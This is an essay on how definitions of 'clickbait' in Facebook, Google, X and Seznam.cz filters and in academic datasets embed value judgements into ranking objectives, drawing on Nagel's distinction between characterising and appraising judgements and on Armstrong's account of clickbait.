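# How Definitions Such as "Clickbait" Carry Value Judgements into AI Objectives

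## What a clickbait filter does and where its makers choose

"Clickbait" is a disparaging word for online headlines, and sometimes whole articles, that attract clicks but don't give readers enough in return. Since the mid-2010s, companies that run large feeds of posts and news have built filters to find such items and show them less often. Their engineers must turn the word into something a program can check, and they must also decide, usually without saying so, which articles readers are right to want. The same thing happens whenever developers turn an everyday word of praise or blame, such as "high-quality" or "toxic", into something for a machine to increase or reduce. Clickbait is a convenient first case because several companies have published their definitions.

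The rule "headlines that begin with a number are clickbait" would catch an invented headline such as "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke". Part of the rule is plain description, because people who check whether a headline begins with a number will agree. But calling the headline clickbait is also a value judgement, a claim about whether something is good, bad or worth wanting. It implies that people who click on the headline should not want the article, so hiding it from their feeds helps them. The "7" does not support that judgement, which is plainly false for a reader whose father has just begun to slur his words.

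The stroke article is a listicle, an article in the form of a numbered list. A company can end up penalising listicles even if nobody there writes a rule about numbers. Following one real filter from start to finish helps show how.

### From labelled examples to a lower place in the feed

In August 2016 Facebook added a clickbait filter to News Feed, its users' ranked stream of posts. Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that Facebook's staff first sorted tens of thousands of headlines. The staff asked whether each headline withheld information that a reader needs to understand what the article is about, and whether it exaggerated the article and so created misleading expectations.

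The category that someone assigns to an example, here "clickbait" or "not clickbait", is its label. Before any program ran, people at Facebook had chosen the questions, the headlines, and the colleagues who would answer. A team reviewed thousands of the headlines and checked one another's work. Such checking makes labels consistent, but it cannot show that the two questions were the right ones, because every reviewer answered the same two.

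Next the engineers chose features, which are measurable properties of an item that a system uses, such as "the headline begins with a number". Facebook's program looked for phrases that are common in clickbait headlines but not in others, a method similar to that of many email spam filters. The program therefore measured something different from what the staff judged. For example, the staff counted "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" as exaggerated, on the grounds that apples only do harm if you eat too many every day. That judgement requires some knowledge of apples, and the program could check only the wording.

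A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories, using written rules or patterns learned from labelled examples. Facebook did not publish its calculation, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the staff label 2,000 headlines, half of them clickbait, and 300 of the clickbait headlines begin with a number, compared with 100 of the others. A classifier that uses only this feature will give "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" a 75% chance of being clickbait, because 300 of the 400 headlines that begin with a number are clickbait. Nobody wrote this rule, and perhaps none of the staff believe it.

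The 75% also depends on which headlines the staff collected. Suppose that only one headline in ten in the real feed is clickbait, and that clickbait and other headlines each begin with a number as often as before. A thousand headlines from the feed will then include 30 clickbait headlines that begin with a number and 90 others that do, so the chance that such a headline is clickbait drops to 25%. The seemingly routine choice of which headlines to collect can therefore determine whether the stroke headline is rated as probably clickbait.

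Someone has to set a threshold, the probability of clickbait above which the system demotes a headline. If the engineers think that demoting a useful article is four times as bad as letting a piece of clickbait through, the system should act only above 80%, because at 80% the two expected losses are equal (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). The stroke headline, at 75%, is then not demoted. If they think the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50% and the headline is demoted. Data about headlines can't determine the four-to-one ratio, which is a judgement about how much worse it is for a reader to miss a useful article than to waste a minute on clickbait. The ratio should surely be different for stroke symptoms than for celebrity shoes.

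A filter's makers must also decide what to act on, and how. Facebook's 2016 system identified clickbait posts and traced them to web domains and to Pages, the public profiles of publishers and other organisations. It then placed links lower in News Feed if they came from a Page or domain that "consistently" posted clickbait. Peysakhovich and Hendrix don't specify how often that is. An article without a clickbait headline is therefore demoted if it comes from an offending Page, while a Page that posts clickbait only occasionally can avoid demotion. Facebook chose to demote links rather than remove them, and it let a Page recover once the Page stopped posting clickbait.

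A clickbait filter serves an objective, the quantity that developers build or train an AI system to increase. Peysakhovich and Hendrix state that News Feed aims to rank highest what is most important to each person. No program can measure importance directly, so a feed has to count things it can record, such as clicks. The filter corrects that count by, in effect, making some clicks worth less than others, and the people who define clickbait decide which clicks those are.

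### Facebook's changing definition

Two years earlier, in August 2014, Facebook had defined the word differently. In *News Feed FYI*, El-Arini and Tang used "click-baiting" for links whose headlines urge people to click but tell them little about what they will find. Such posts drew many clicks, which moved them higher in the feed, where more people saw them. To justify intervening, El-Arini and Tang cited a survey in which people preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the full article.

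Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, noticed at once that the 2014 filter ignored the wording of headlines. It relied on what readers did after clicking. El-Arini and Tang took time spent away from Facebook as a sign that readers had found something valuable, and a quick return as a sign that they had not. Many clicks with few likes or comments also counted against a link. So Facebook defined clickbait by what a headline leaves out but detected it by how readers behave, and these can give different results. A worried reader could open the stroke article, find the answer in twenty seconds and return to Facebook without liking anything. Both signals would then count against the article, even though it had delivered what its headline promised.

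The survey is weak evidence for the filter. El-Arini and Tang call it an initial survey and don't report how many people responded or how the question was worded. They found that people preferred informative headlines 80% of the time, which Fortune (2016) later reported as 80% of readers preferring "genuine" posts to trick headlines. A preference for informative headlines is also little reason to filter out lists, since a headline like "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" does help a reader decide whether to click.

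Still, the survey showed a conflict between the headlines people clicked on and the ones they said they wanted, and Facebook chose to follow what people said. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it relied on clicks instead. El-Arini and Tang reported that links in Facebook's standard preview format had received twice as many clicks as links in photo captions, treated this as a sign of what people prefer, and promised to favour the preview format. There may be a good reason to trust clicks in one case and not the other, because the preview also gives readers more information before they click. But that reason depends on a judgement about what makes a click good, which cannot be derived from click counts.

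Facebook next gave reading time more weight. In April 2016, Facebook's *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (2016) added to the ranking a prediction of how likely a user was to click on an article and then spend time on it, excluding loading time. But people kept complaining about clickbait, and some Pages kept relying on it. Facebook therefore introduced the August 2016 filter, which was the first to examine the wording of headlines. It checked them for withholding and exaggeration.

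In May 2017, Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) announced in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that Facebook would score withholding and exaggeration separately. They said this detected the different kinds of clickbait better, but published no error rates. The labelled collection had grown to hundreds of thousands of headlines, and the filter now also acted on single posts, so it could catch a lurid headline from a Page that rarely posted clickbait.

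The table applies each version to the same headlines. Facebook gave all but the stroke headline as examples of clickbait, in 2016 or 2017. The other verdicts follow from the published wording.

| Headline | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" | Fits the definition; sinks if readers hurry back or seldom like or comment | Clickbait: withholds | High on withholding only |
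| "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" | Escapes the definition, since the claim is in the headline; sinks only if readers react badly | Clickbait: exaggerates | High on exaggeration only |
| "WOW! Ginger tea is the secret to everlasting youth. You've GOT to see this!" | As for the apples | Clickbait: exaggerates | High on exaggeration |
| "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" | Escapes the definition; may sink because readers finish quickly | Depends on the meaning of "withhold" | Depends on the meaning of "withhold" |

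The last row is uncertain because Facebook worded the test in two ways. It asked staff whether a headline withheld information that a reader needs to understand what the article is about. The stroke headline passes that test because its subject is clear. But Peysakhovich and Hendrix also describe clickbait as leaving out crucial information, which forces people to click "to find out the answer". A strict reviewer could fail the headline on that wording, because it names none of the seven signs. The general descriptions from 2016 and 2017 add that publishers withhold information "intentionally", and a reviewer who sees only a headline has to guess the publisher's intention.

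### Were lists the target?

Some reporters took the 2014 announcement as an attack on listicles. Geier (2014), in *Facebook is cracking down on ‘clickbait’ in your news feed*, opened by warning anyone who enjoyed "listicle after listicle" about celebrity fashion that the change might upset them, and told "the other 99% of the population" that they would be thrilled. El-Arini and Tang had not mentioned lists, so the link between listicles and clickbait was Geier's own. Geier also supplied the 99% figure, which no survey supports.

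Others expected lists to do well. Nieman Lab reasoned that people read, share and comment on original material even in list form, so Facebook was "probably fine with it". A commenter called this a huge assumption and asked for facts, which Nieman Lab had not given. John Herrman, a writer at The Awl, posted that time on site favours many things that media people equate with clickbait. The Awl, discussing a Facebook change meant to show more high-quality articles, called the company's standard "an engineer's definition of quality". It argued that the standard in practice caught spam but left alone the hugely popular sites full of blaring headlines and image lists, because people spend a lot of time on them.

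If readers spend four minutes on a list of forty captioned photographs and thirty seconds on a list of the seven signs of a stroke, a ranking based on reading time scores the photographs eight times as high. Digiday, a trade publication for media companies, objected in 2014 that Facebook was assuming that stories were more valuable if they took longer to read. This put publishers who wrote for phones at a disadvantage, because the average Facebook visit lasted 5 minutes on a phone and 13.2 minutes on a desktop computer. Matt Galligan of Circa, a news service that aimed for brevity, protested that a short story was not necessarily clickbait.

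Nobody in this argument had measured what happened to lists, but their disagreement shows how much the published definition left open. Readers of the same announcement could expect opposite results for lists, depending on whether they focused on the word "clickbait" or on the measurements behind it.

### What publishers meant by the word

Publishers could not agree on a definition either. In November 2014 Ben Smith, editor-in-chief of BuzzFeed News, wrote that BuzzFeed did not do clickbait, because its stories delivered what the headlines promised. Critics replied with links to BuzzFeed's own pages. Digiday then collected definitions from around the industry, and the stroke headline would be judged differently under nearly every one.

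Julia Turner, editor-in-chief of the online magazine Slate, agreed with Smith that clickbait promises something the story does not deliver. By this definition, the headline is not clickbait as long as the article lists seven real signs. Alex Mizrahi, whose Twitter account @HuffPoSpoilers mocked teasing headlines, objected to headlines that leave out information for "absolutely no reason". Listing all seven signs in the headline would be clumsy, so Mizrahi would probably accept leaving them out. Gabe Rivera, founder of the news aggregator Techmeme, was stricter and saw a kind of bait in any headline that makes readers click for basic facts it could have included. Rivera also said that Smith had avoided a harder question, whether a company should be built on a large amount of material that many people find unedifying.

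Anthony De Rosa, the editor-in-chief of Circa, defined clickbait as low-quality, formulaic content, with little redeeming value, that publishers produce to drive up page views. A numbered list fits the word "formulaic", but the rest of the definition requires judging the article's worth and the publisher's motives, which a program cannot determine from a headline. De Rosa added that the public's understanding of the word mattered more than any editor's.

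The Awl's editors denied that there was any disagreement. They wrote that clickbait is what other people are doing, and that readers use the word for things they dislike. The journalist Charlie Warzel had made a similar joke in August, in a post that Nieman Lab quoted. Brandon Gorrell, co-publisher of the website Thought Catalog, preferred Facebook's 2014 wording but thought that definitions differ because people value different things. For example, a listicle might bore a thirty-year-old New Yorker with a liberal arts degree and still give real insight to millions of younger people elsewhere.

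Quartz's *Facebook can't kill clickbait*, a reply to the 2016 filter, applies this tolerant principle inconsistently. It accepts listicles as a form, and allows that one full of animated images might offer a valuable analysis of monetary policy. It defines clickbait by purpose, as a piece that exists only to show advertisements and does not aim to inform, convince or entertain. One has to read a piece to know whether it meets that definition, so Facebook was testing the wrong thing when it tested headlines. Yet the essay opens by welcoming anything that spares its writer from worrying about "the 12 signs of a magnesium deficiency", a headline with almost the same form as the stroke headline. The writer had presumably read such articles and regretted it, which is a reason to hide them from that writer, but a reader with a deficiency might want to see them.

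### Google and X in 2026

Facebook's two criteria have spread to Google. On 5 February 2026 Google (2026) released an update to Discover, its personalised feed of articles, and promised less sensational content and clickbait. Google said that people in its tests found the new feed "more useful and worthwhile", but gave no figures. *Google updates its Get on Discover recommendations*, by the marketing agency Momentic, reproduces the accompanying advice to publishers, which is to avoid misleading or exaggerated details in titles, snippets and images, and not to withhold information that a reader needs to understand what the content is about. Apart from the mention of snippets and images, these are nearly the same criteria that Facebook's staff used in 2016.

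Search Engine Journal's *Google Revises Discover Guidelines Alongside Core Update* compared the old and new advice and found that Google had begun to name "clickbait" and "sensationalism" as tactics to avoid, where it had earlier described the conduct, although the old text did contain the phrase "non-clickbait". Google's *Discover content policies* also forbid previews that promise details the article does not contain, and Google may remove offenders from Discover altogether. This rule covers the broken promise Turner describes, but a truthful list of stroke symptoms would comply with it.

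The update took just over three weeks to reach its first audience, English-language users in the United States. In the same monthly round-up, Search Engine Roundtable's *March 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) repeated speculation, unconfirmed by Google, that its search engine had begun to penalise "self-promotional listicles". According to Google slides that Southern (2026) reported on 4 December in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, Discover also uses signals against "AI slop", a scornful name for poor machine-made content, and runs an eligibility check that filters out "low-quality" material. Both terms need defining, as "clickbait" does, and raise the same questions about who defines them.

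In April 2026 Nikita Bier, head of product at X (formerly Twitter), announced cuts in the payments the company makes to popular accounts. The cuts mainly targeted aggregators, accounts that repost other people's material. La Nación reported a 60% cut, but Bier's own post, which Impress Watch's *X、収益分配を刷新 拡散者でなく「オリジナル」作者に還元* (2026) reproduces in English, described payments as "reduced to 60%", a 40% cut, with another 20% deduction to follow in the next payment cycle.

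Bier also announced a permanent deduction for accounts that habitually post "BREAKING". This is much like the rule about numbers, since a program can find the word at the start of a post as easily as it can find a digit, but someone must decide how often counts as "habitually". Lautier, in *X réduit la rémunération des comptes clickbait*, complained that nobody knew how many such posts a week would bring the penalty, and that serious creators feared being caught by it. One account with 1.6 million followers, which X had stopped paying, had used the word 91 times in a week, so any reasonable threshold would have caught it. Accounts that use the word less often are harder to judge, because a busy news reporter and an engagement farmer may post it equally often.

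In July X did publish a threshold for a related offence, engagement bait. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that accounts would lose their place in the payment programme if they asked for engagement three or more times, for example by offering to follow everyone who replies. Grok, X's AI model, finds the violations. A threshold of three is easy to apply, but Bier gave no reason for choosing it over two or ten.

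X's standing rules do not include any of this in the form Bier announced. According to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, the programme where the cuts took place closed on 7 September 2026. The rules of its successor, in X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, contain neither "BREAKING" nor "clickbait". They require original work, exclude compilations that add no substantial new perspective, and forbid users to ask for engagement "repeatedly", without specifying the number three. X says its list of requirements is not exhaustive, so it may still penalise "BREAKING", but the only public evidence for that rule is Bier's posts about the earlier programme.

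X also chose a different consequence from Facebook's. According to La Nación, Bier promised that X would never restrict anyone's reach and would only refuse to pay for manipulation. An account that habitually posts "BREAKING" therefore keeps its place in the feed, whereas an offending Page on Facebook ranks lower and an article that breaks Google's policies can disappear from Discover. X's new programme pays for each view by a paying subscriber with at least half the post on screen, so an eye-catching opening still helps to attract those views.

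There are four views of what "clickbait" means and who may define it, and each offers a different way to judge these choices. The first is that clickbait consists of visible features of headlines, which researchers can identify by labelling examples, as the makers of academic clickbait datasets do. The second, which the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong defends, is that calling something clickbait means guessing what readers really want and when they act against it. The third, suggested by some philosophers' work on words like "cruel", is that "clickbait" describes and condemns at once, so nobody can remove the condemnation and keep a neutral category. The fourth is that readers should decide for themselves, by saying which headlines they regret clicking on.

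## The view that clickbait can be defined by visible features

Someone who holds this view would say that "headlines that begin with a number are clickbait" combines a description with a judgement. They would argue that a detector should report only what a headline does, for example that it begins with a number or raises a question without answering it. Other people can then decide separately, using other evidence, whether such headlines are bad for readers.

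Defining clickbait by visible features has practical advantages. People who disagree about what is worth reading can still agree about how a headline is worded. The definition also gives publishers something specific to fix, such as a missing actor's name, which the label "clickbait" alone does not. Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*. They rewrote real news headlines using a catalogue of tactics, such as exaggeration, and trained a classifier to name the tactics in each headline.

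In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel (1961) gave the general argument for such a split. He distinguished two senses of "value judgement" in reply to critics who thought that nobody can describe human behaviour without judging it. A physiologist who compares an animal's red blood cells with a normal count and concludes that the animal is anaemic makes a characterising value judgement, which is an estimate of how far something meets a standard. If the physiologist adds that anaemia is undesirable, that is an appraising value judgement, an expression of approval or disapproval. The first judgement does not commit anyone to the second, but nobody can consistently deplore an animal's anaemia unless they can establish on independent grounds that the animal has it.

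On this account, a reviewer who estimates how much information the headline "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" withholds is characterising it, and a manager who decides that such headlines should rank lower in the feed is appraising them. Nagel admitted that in ordinary speech many words, such as "cruel", both characterise and appraise. But a physicist who calls a pump inefficient is also expressing disapproval, and can still measure its efficiency. Nagel concluded that separating the two judgements is often hard in practice but always possible in principle.

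### Headlines from BuzzFeed and Wikinews

Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues (2016), in *Stop Clickbait*, made one of the first attempts to detect clickbait from wording. They collected 8,069 articles from five sites that they knew published a lot of clickbait, including BuzzFeed and Upworthy. Six volunteers labelled the headlines, at least three to each article, and the majority called 7,623 of them clickbait. The examples of non-clickbait came from Wikinews, a news site written by volunteers. The researchers accepted all of these without having each headline labelled, because the Wikinews community verifies each article and follows a style guide.

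They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 for the volunteers. This statistic measures agreement between raters after discounting the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two raters agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree if they assigned labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The majority called 94% of these headlines clickbait. If individual votes were split in about the same way, two volunteers would agree about 90% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.79 would mean they agreed about 98% of the time.

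The classifier used 14 features, including a number at the start of the headline, the headline's length, exaggerated words, and contractions such as "you'll". Contractions appeared in nearly 22% of the clickbait headlines and 0.6% of the others. The best version classified 93% of headlines correctly in a test on 7,500 of each kind.

It is less clear that the detector was recognising clickbait. The most common subjects of the clickbait headlines included "dog", "mom" and "photos", while those of the Wikinews headlines included "bomb", "earthquake" and "Obama". A program could do well by learning to tell BuzzFeed's topics and house style from those of Wikinews, without learning what makes a headline clickbait. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, make this objection to several collections on which detectors have near-perfect scores. Potthast, Gollub and colleagues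 (2018), in *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter*, also distrust the volunteers' high agreement, because the headlines reached them already sorted by source, and the researchers seem not to have hidden or mixed the sources. The choice of sources is also a problem for Nagel's split. Someone who picks sites because they are notorious for clickbait is relying on their reputation, which includes the disapproval that the detector was supposed to leave out.

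Chakraborty and colleagues did look at the second decision separately. They showed 200 clickbait headlines to 12 regular news readers and asked which ones they would have clicked on and which they would have liked to block. To compare two readers, they divided the number of headlines both had marked by the number at least one had marked. The average was 0.13 for clicking and 0.15 for blocking. If two readers each wanted to block 50 headlines, a score of 0.15 would mean they had about 13 in common, roughly what two people choosing 50 at random would share. The researchers don't report how many headlines each reader marked, so the overlap may have been better than chance, but it was small.

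This result fits the first view. All 200 headlines had the typical features of clickbait, but readers differed over what to do about them, as we would expect if characterising and appraising are different things. Chakraborty and colleagues drew a similar practical conclusion. They kept one detector for everybody and trained a separate blocker for each reader on that reader's own choices.

The most accurate blocker, which scored 81% on the survey data, compared the patterns of headlines. It replaced numbers with a placeholder and most content words with their parts of speech, so "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" would look much like "9 Weird Uses of a Banana". If a reader had blocked a few headlines like the second, it could block the first as well. A blocker that compared topics would be less likely to make that mistake, but it scored only 75%. When 37 people tried the pattern blocker as a browser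 extension, 16 of them blocked more than ten headlines, and they reported that 89% of the links it then blocked for them should have been blocked. That figure does not count links it should have blocked but missed.

### Asking how heavily a post baits

The Webis research group in Germany tried to avoid both selecting notorious sites and forcing a yes-or-no judgement. Over five months, Potthast and colleagues collected 38,517 tweets from the 27 news publishers whose posts people shared most on Twitter, taking at most ten per publisher per day. Five paid online workers rated each tweet as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting.

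Potthast and Hagen (2018) explain in *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* that every post containing a link baits clicks to some extent, and that whether the baiting is "immoderate or deceptive" is subjective. So the group worded its question to ask how heavily a post used clickbait techniques, and left open whether it was clickbait. This is close to Nagel's characterising judgement, and is the most careful attempt among the early datasets to collect one.

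Agreement was nevertheless poor, with a kappa of 0.21 on the four-point scale and 0.36 after the researchers merged the four answers into two classes. About a quarter of the tweets were classed as clickbait, so two raters would agree roughly 62% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.36 means that they agreed about 76% of the time. Careless workers probably don't explain the poor agreement, because the researchers reviewed more than 600,000 ratings and rejected 35.9% of them, and trained experts had reached a kappa of only 0.35 on an earlier, smaller collection.

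A better explanation is that the raters had no common standard. Nagel's physiologist can compare a red-cell count with a normal one, even if the normal count varies with age and altitude, but there is no normal amount of baiting. The instructions quoted three definitions, from Facebook, Wikipedia and @HuffPoSpoilers, an account that mocked teasing headlines. A rater deciding whether a post is "considerably" clickbaiting still has to choose what to compare it with.

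The group then invited other researchers to predict the average ratings, and 13 teams submitted working detectors. The best detector reached an F1 score of 0.683 on the two-class version of the task. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that the raters considered clickbait (here 72%), with recall, the share of clickbait that the detector finds (65%). The detector's accuracy was 86%. The gap between this and the 93% of Chakraborty and colleagues is larger than it looks, because most of the tweets were not clickbait and another entry that flagged almost nothing was still right 76% of the time.

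Mordecki and colleagues think the trouble came from letting each rater decide where clickbait begins. Their work is the best recent evidence that clickbait can be defined by visible features. They define it as the deliberate omission of information to arouse curiosity, so exaggeration or a broken promise alone doesn't count. Since raters can't see a writer's intentions, they looked for omitted information that was not obvious from context and would entice people to click. Three raters labelled 3,500 tweets from 18 Spanish-language news sources and reached a kappa of 0.825. Two of them had written the definition, and all three had discussed their disagreements over a practice sample. The result therefore shows that a small group can learn to apply the rule together, but raters without that preparation might agree less.

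Applying the definition of clickbait used by Mordecki and colleagues requires judging what readers know and what matters to them. Mordecki and colleagues label "A golfer tested positive for coronavirus during the PGA Tour tournament" as not clickbait, because in June 2020 the infection was itself the news. A similar headline from that November, about an unnamed Real Madrid player, is clickbait, because by then matches went ahead anyway and readers wanted to know who would miss the game. When a positive test postponed a basketball game, they decided that the answer depended on how much a reader cares about the NBA, and made it a rule to label such cases as not clickbait. What readers know and care about are questions of fact that a survey could answer, but the answers are not visible in the headline.

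### The stroke headline under each definition

Under the number rule, "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" is clickbait. Facebook's two criteria are exaggeration and withholding information. The headline does not exaggerate, and whether it withholds information depends on which of Facebook's wordings a reviewer follows. Webis raters judge the degree to which a headline is clickbait. If three raters answered "slightly" and two answered "not", most would see some baiting and none would see much.

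Mordecki and colleagues would probably call the stroke headline clickbait. They apply the label to a tweet that offered readers the day's dollar price, even though the article gave the price as promised. They excuse a headline about 17 infections in a sports team for not naming the players, but only because the number was the news. Readers open the stroke article to learn what the seven signs are, not how many there are. Nofar and colleagues would more clearly count the headline as clickbait, since they write that listicles "inherently promise" that the complete information is inside, and so bait the click.

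An invented headline, "A Spoonful of Honey Prevents Strokes", could appear above an article that reports a small study of blood pressure. The headline has no number and leaves no gap to fill, so it passes both the number rule and the test of Mordecki and colleagues. Facebook's criterion of exaggeration would catch it. Raters answering the Webis question might catch it too, since Potthast and Hagen count exaggerated statements among the typical techniques. Each definition is clear enough to use, but a company that adopts either of the first two will demote the useful stroke article and let the misleading one through. The features alone give the company no reason to choose a different definition.

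### How a judgement becomes a feature

In *How learners produce data from text in classifying clickbait*, Horton, Chao and colleagues (2023) interviewed six pairs of American undergraduates to study how people choose features. The students sorted five headlines into clickbait and news, then saw the correct labels and explained how they had decided. Some said that clickbait was meant to make readers curious. Some also pointed to its subject matter, which they described as "everyday problems" and "inconsequential".

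Calling an article inconsequential is an appraisal, because it means that the article isn't worth much attention. Next the students wrote instructions for new employees. One pair wrote that a headline is most likely clickbait if it suggests a certain number of items to represent some phenomenon or "solve a daily problem". Finally they had to find rules that a computer could apply. A student the researchers call Kevin suggested looking for headlines that start with a numeral, and his partner, Leela, suggested that headlines without a place name could go into a "potential clickbait pile". Both rules would flag the stroke headline, which starts with a numeral and names no place because the symptoms of a stroke are the same everywhere.

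By the last step the students no longer needed the word "inconsequential". A program that counts numerals looks neutral, and its code contains no opinion about which articles matter. The study is small, and Horton and colleagues don't report that the students who used the word also proposed the rule about numerals. So it shows one way a judgement of worth can turn into a feature, but not how often that happens. Workers in the Webis researchers' trials showed the same tendency. They often marked gossip as clickbait, and the researchers added a note telling them not to confuse irrelevance with clickbait. In doing so, the researchers chose not to treat trivial subject matter as part of the concept.

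*Click it or Leave it* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) still uses numbers in headlines as a feature. It combines a language model's numerical representation of each headline with 15 measurements of its style, which raised F1 from 0.864 to 0.909. The paper also defines a "baitness" score between 0 and 1, the average of four components. A number in a headline typically adds a third of a point to one component, and so about 0.08 to the score. Another component rises as the text becomes easier to read, so the formula would penalise health services for trying to write their warnings in short, common words.

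Michaluk and colleagues could answer that these features are only statistical signs, which they kept because they improved the predictions. That is fair, but the model predicts labels, and many of those came with a public dataset that draws on BuzzFeed, Upworthy and ViralNova. A feature can therefore improve the predictions by recognising the style of sites with a bad reputation.

### From a score to a place in the feed

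To turn the graded Webis ratings into labels, Michaluk and colleagues counted a post as clickbait if its median rating was at least 0.5, on a scale where "slightly" is 0.33 and "considerably" is 0.66. With five raters, a post needs at least three answers of "considerably" or "heavily" to qualify. The stroke headline, which three raters marked "slightly", is not clickbait by this rule, but it is under the cut-off of 0.33 that they also tried.

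The right cut-off depends on which mistake is worse. Nagel discusses the same problem for a manufacturer that must either sell or destroy a batch of medicine after three of a hundred guinea pigs fall gravely ill. He accepted that a rule for such decisions presupposes appraising judgements, but denied that every inquiry works this way. A physicist choosing between two hypotheses about atoms may have nothing at stake except getting the answer right. The Webis group is in roughly the physicist's position when it publishes graded ratings, but a company that uses those ratings to demote articles must weigh the harm of each mistake, as the manufacturer does.

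The Czech company Seznam.cz, which runs a feed with millions of daily users, has published the calculation that it tested. Blahut, Koupil and colleagues, in *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System*, start with a rank score that combines the predicted chance of a click with the predicted reading time. A classifier gives each title a clickbait score, c, between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies the rank score by this factor:

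f(c) = (1 − w) + w / (1 + (d / (1 − d))^(1 − 2(c − h)/(l − h)))

The curve stays near 1 for low clickbait scores, falls steeply in the middle and levels off.

| Symbol | Value in the test | What the choice decides |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0 to 1, from the classifier | How much this title counts as clickbait |
| h | 0.1 | The clickbait score at which the penalty begins to matter |
| l | 0.5 | The score at which the penalty is almost complete |
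| d | 0.03 | How abruptly the penalty sets in: 3% of it applies at h and 97% at l |
| w | 0.6 | The largest share of its rank score that an article can lose |

With these values, a title that scores 0.1 keeps 98% of its rank score, one that scores 0.3 keeps 70%, and one that scores 0.5 keeps 42%. No title keeps less than 40%. Suppose the stroke article has a rank score of 10 and a clickbait score of 0.4, and an article about a film star's kitchen has a rank score of 6 and a clickbait score of 0.1. After the penalty, the stroke article has 4.9 and the kitchen article has 5.9, so the kitchen article ranks first. With the same headlines, the stroke article stays ahead if the engineers halve w to 0.3, which leaves it with 7.4, or if they keep w at its original value and raise h and l to 0.5 and 0.9.

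The clickbait score is now part of the feed's objective. Experiments may not be enough to settle the parameters, though Blahut and colleagues chose theirs after a long series of them. In the live test they report, the curve cut the number of times users saw heavy clickbait by 77.9%. Clicks fell by 2.9%, reading time by 1.5%, and "bounces", visits that end almost at once, by 3.3%. A second method, which built the penalty into the training of the ranking model, cut heavy clickbait by 81.4% and bounces by 13.1%. Reading time rose by 2.2%, but clicks fell by 14.7%.

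Blahut and colleagues preferred the curve because they considered it the best trade-off and easier to adjust. Someone who cared mainly about whether readers stayed with what they opened would prefer the second method, which did better on both reading time and bounces. Preferring the curve gives considerable weight to clicks, which clickbait inflates. That may be reasonable for a company that depends on advertising, but the test results can't show that it is right. Blahut and colleagues also observe that some clickbait titles lead to articles that hold readers' interest. The curve penalises those articles too, because the classifier uses only the title.

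### Whether declaring the choices is enough

A defender of the first view can accept all of this and reply that a company doesn't have to hide any of these choices. It could publish where its examples came from, what it asked the raters, which features it used, where it put the threshold and how large the penalty is, with a reason for each. "This headline is clickbait" would then mean that the headline scores above 0.5 on a stated test, which is a factual claim, and anyone who disliked the penalty could dispute it separately.

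The philosopher Herbert Feigl defended a similar procedure. According to *A Historical Perspective on Values* (Franco, 2024), Feigl held that a value judgement can become factual once people stipulate an empirical definition of the value term, much as doctors do with "healthy". He added that no test can show such a definition to be true, and that other definitions remain possible. So if a company stipulates that clickbait means headlines that begin with a number, critics cannot refute the definition by pointing to the stroke article. They can only make the value judgement that it is a bad definition to use for hiding articles from people.

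Nagel thought it "undoubtedly salutary" for researchers to state their value assumptions, but close to "a counsel of perfection", because people are unaware of many of the assumptions they make. A student who proposes the rule about numerals may sincerely believe that it makes no value assumptions. Nagel put more trust in criticism from people with different commitments.

Research on clickbait partly bears this out. Chakraborty and colleagues released their data, and the Webis group found the weakness in choosing headlines by the reputation of their source. Mordecki and colleagues later found the weakness in the instructions to raters that the Webis group had published. But the corrections spread slowly. Eight years after the Webis group's warning, Michaluk and colleagues still trained their detector partly on headlines from BuzzFeed and Upworthy. They have since built it into a browser extension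 that puts coloured "risk" badges beside headlines before anyone clicks (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026, *ClickGuard*).

Such criticism is harder to make when the definition is internal to a company. Seznam.cz has published its curve and the value of every parameter, so outsiders can argue that 60% is too large a penalty. But the classifier that supplies c is internal, and Blahut and colleagues describe its training data only as large and carefully annotated. Outsiders can't find out what the annotators considered clickbait, or how they would have scored a list of the signs of a stroke.

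## The view that clickbait is a guess about what readers really want

Stuart Armstrong defines clickbait, roughly, as what people are likely to click on but would not ultimately want to see. A company can count clicks, but the second half of the definition is about what people really want, as distinct from what they do. An annotator who labels "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" as clickbait is therefore guessing that most people who click on it would rather not have seen it. Armstrong would still object if Seznam.cz published its annotators' instructions, since careful instructions may only lead the annotators to make the same guess.

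This view explains why it seemed wrong to demote the stroke article. If clickbait is defined as whatever scores above 0.5 on a published test, a filter that demotes the article has made no error. The demotion is an error only if the test was supposed to find articles that readers don't want.

Armstrong imagines programmers at a company like Facebook trying to reduce clickbait. They pick some examples, look at how people engage with them, and train a neural network to find other posts with the same kind of engagement. From the many candidates it finds, they label the clear cases of clickbait and non-clickbait, retrain the network, and repeat until it works well. Then they run it on every post and audit it occasionally. They may also examine what the network responds to so they can isolate the main components of clickbait and remove errors.

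He thinks this could work. But the programmers rely on their own idea of clickbait when they choose the first examples, label the candidates, decide how many rounds to run, adjust the network's settings, judge the audits and pick out the main components. Most of these choices feel like engineering. Suppose the network flags the stroke headline in the third round, and a programmer relabels it and retrains the network. The programmer will probably think of this as fixing a bug, but it also builds in a claim that people want to read about strokes.

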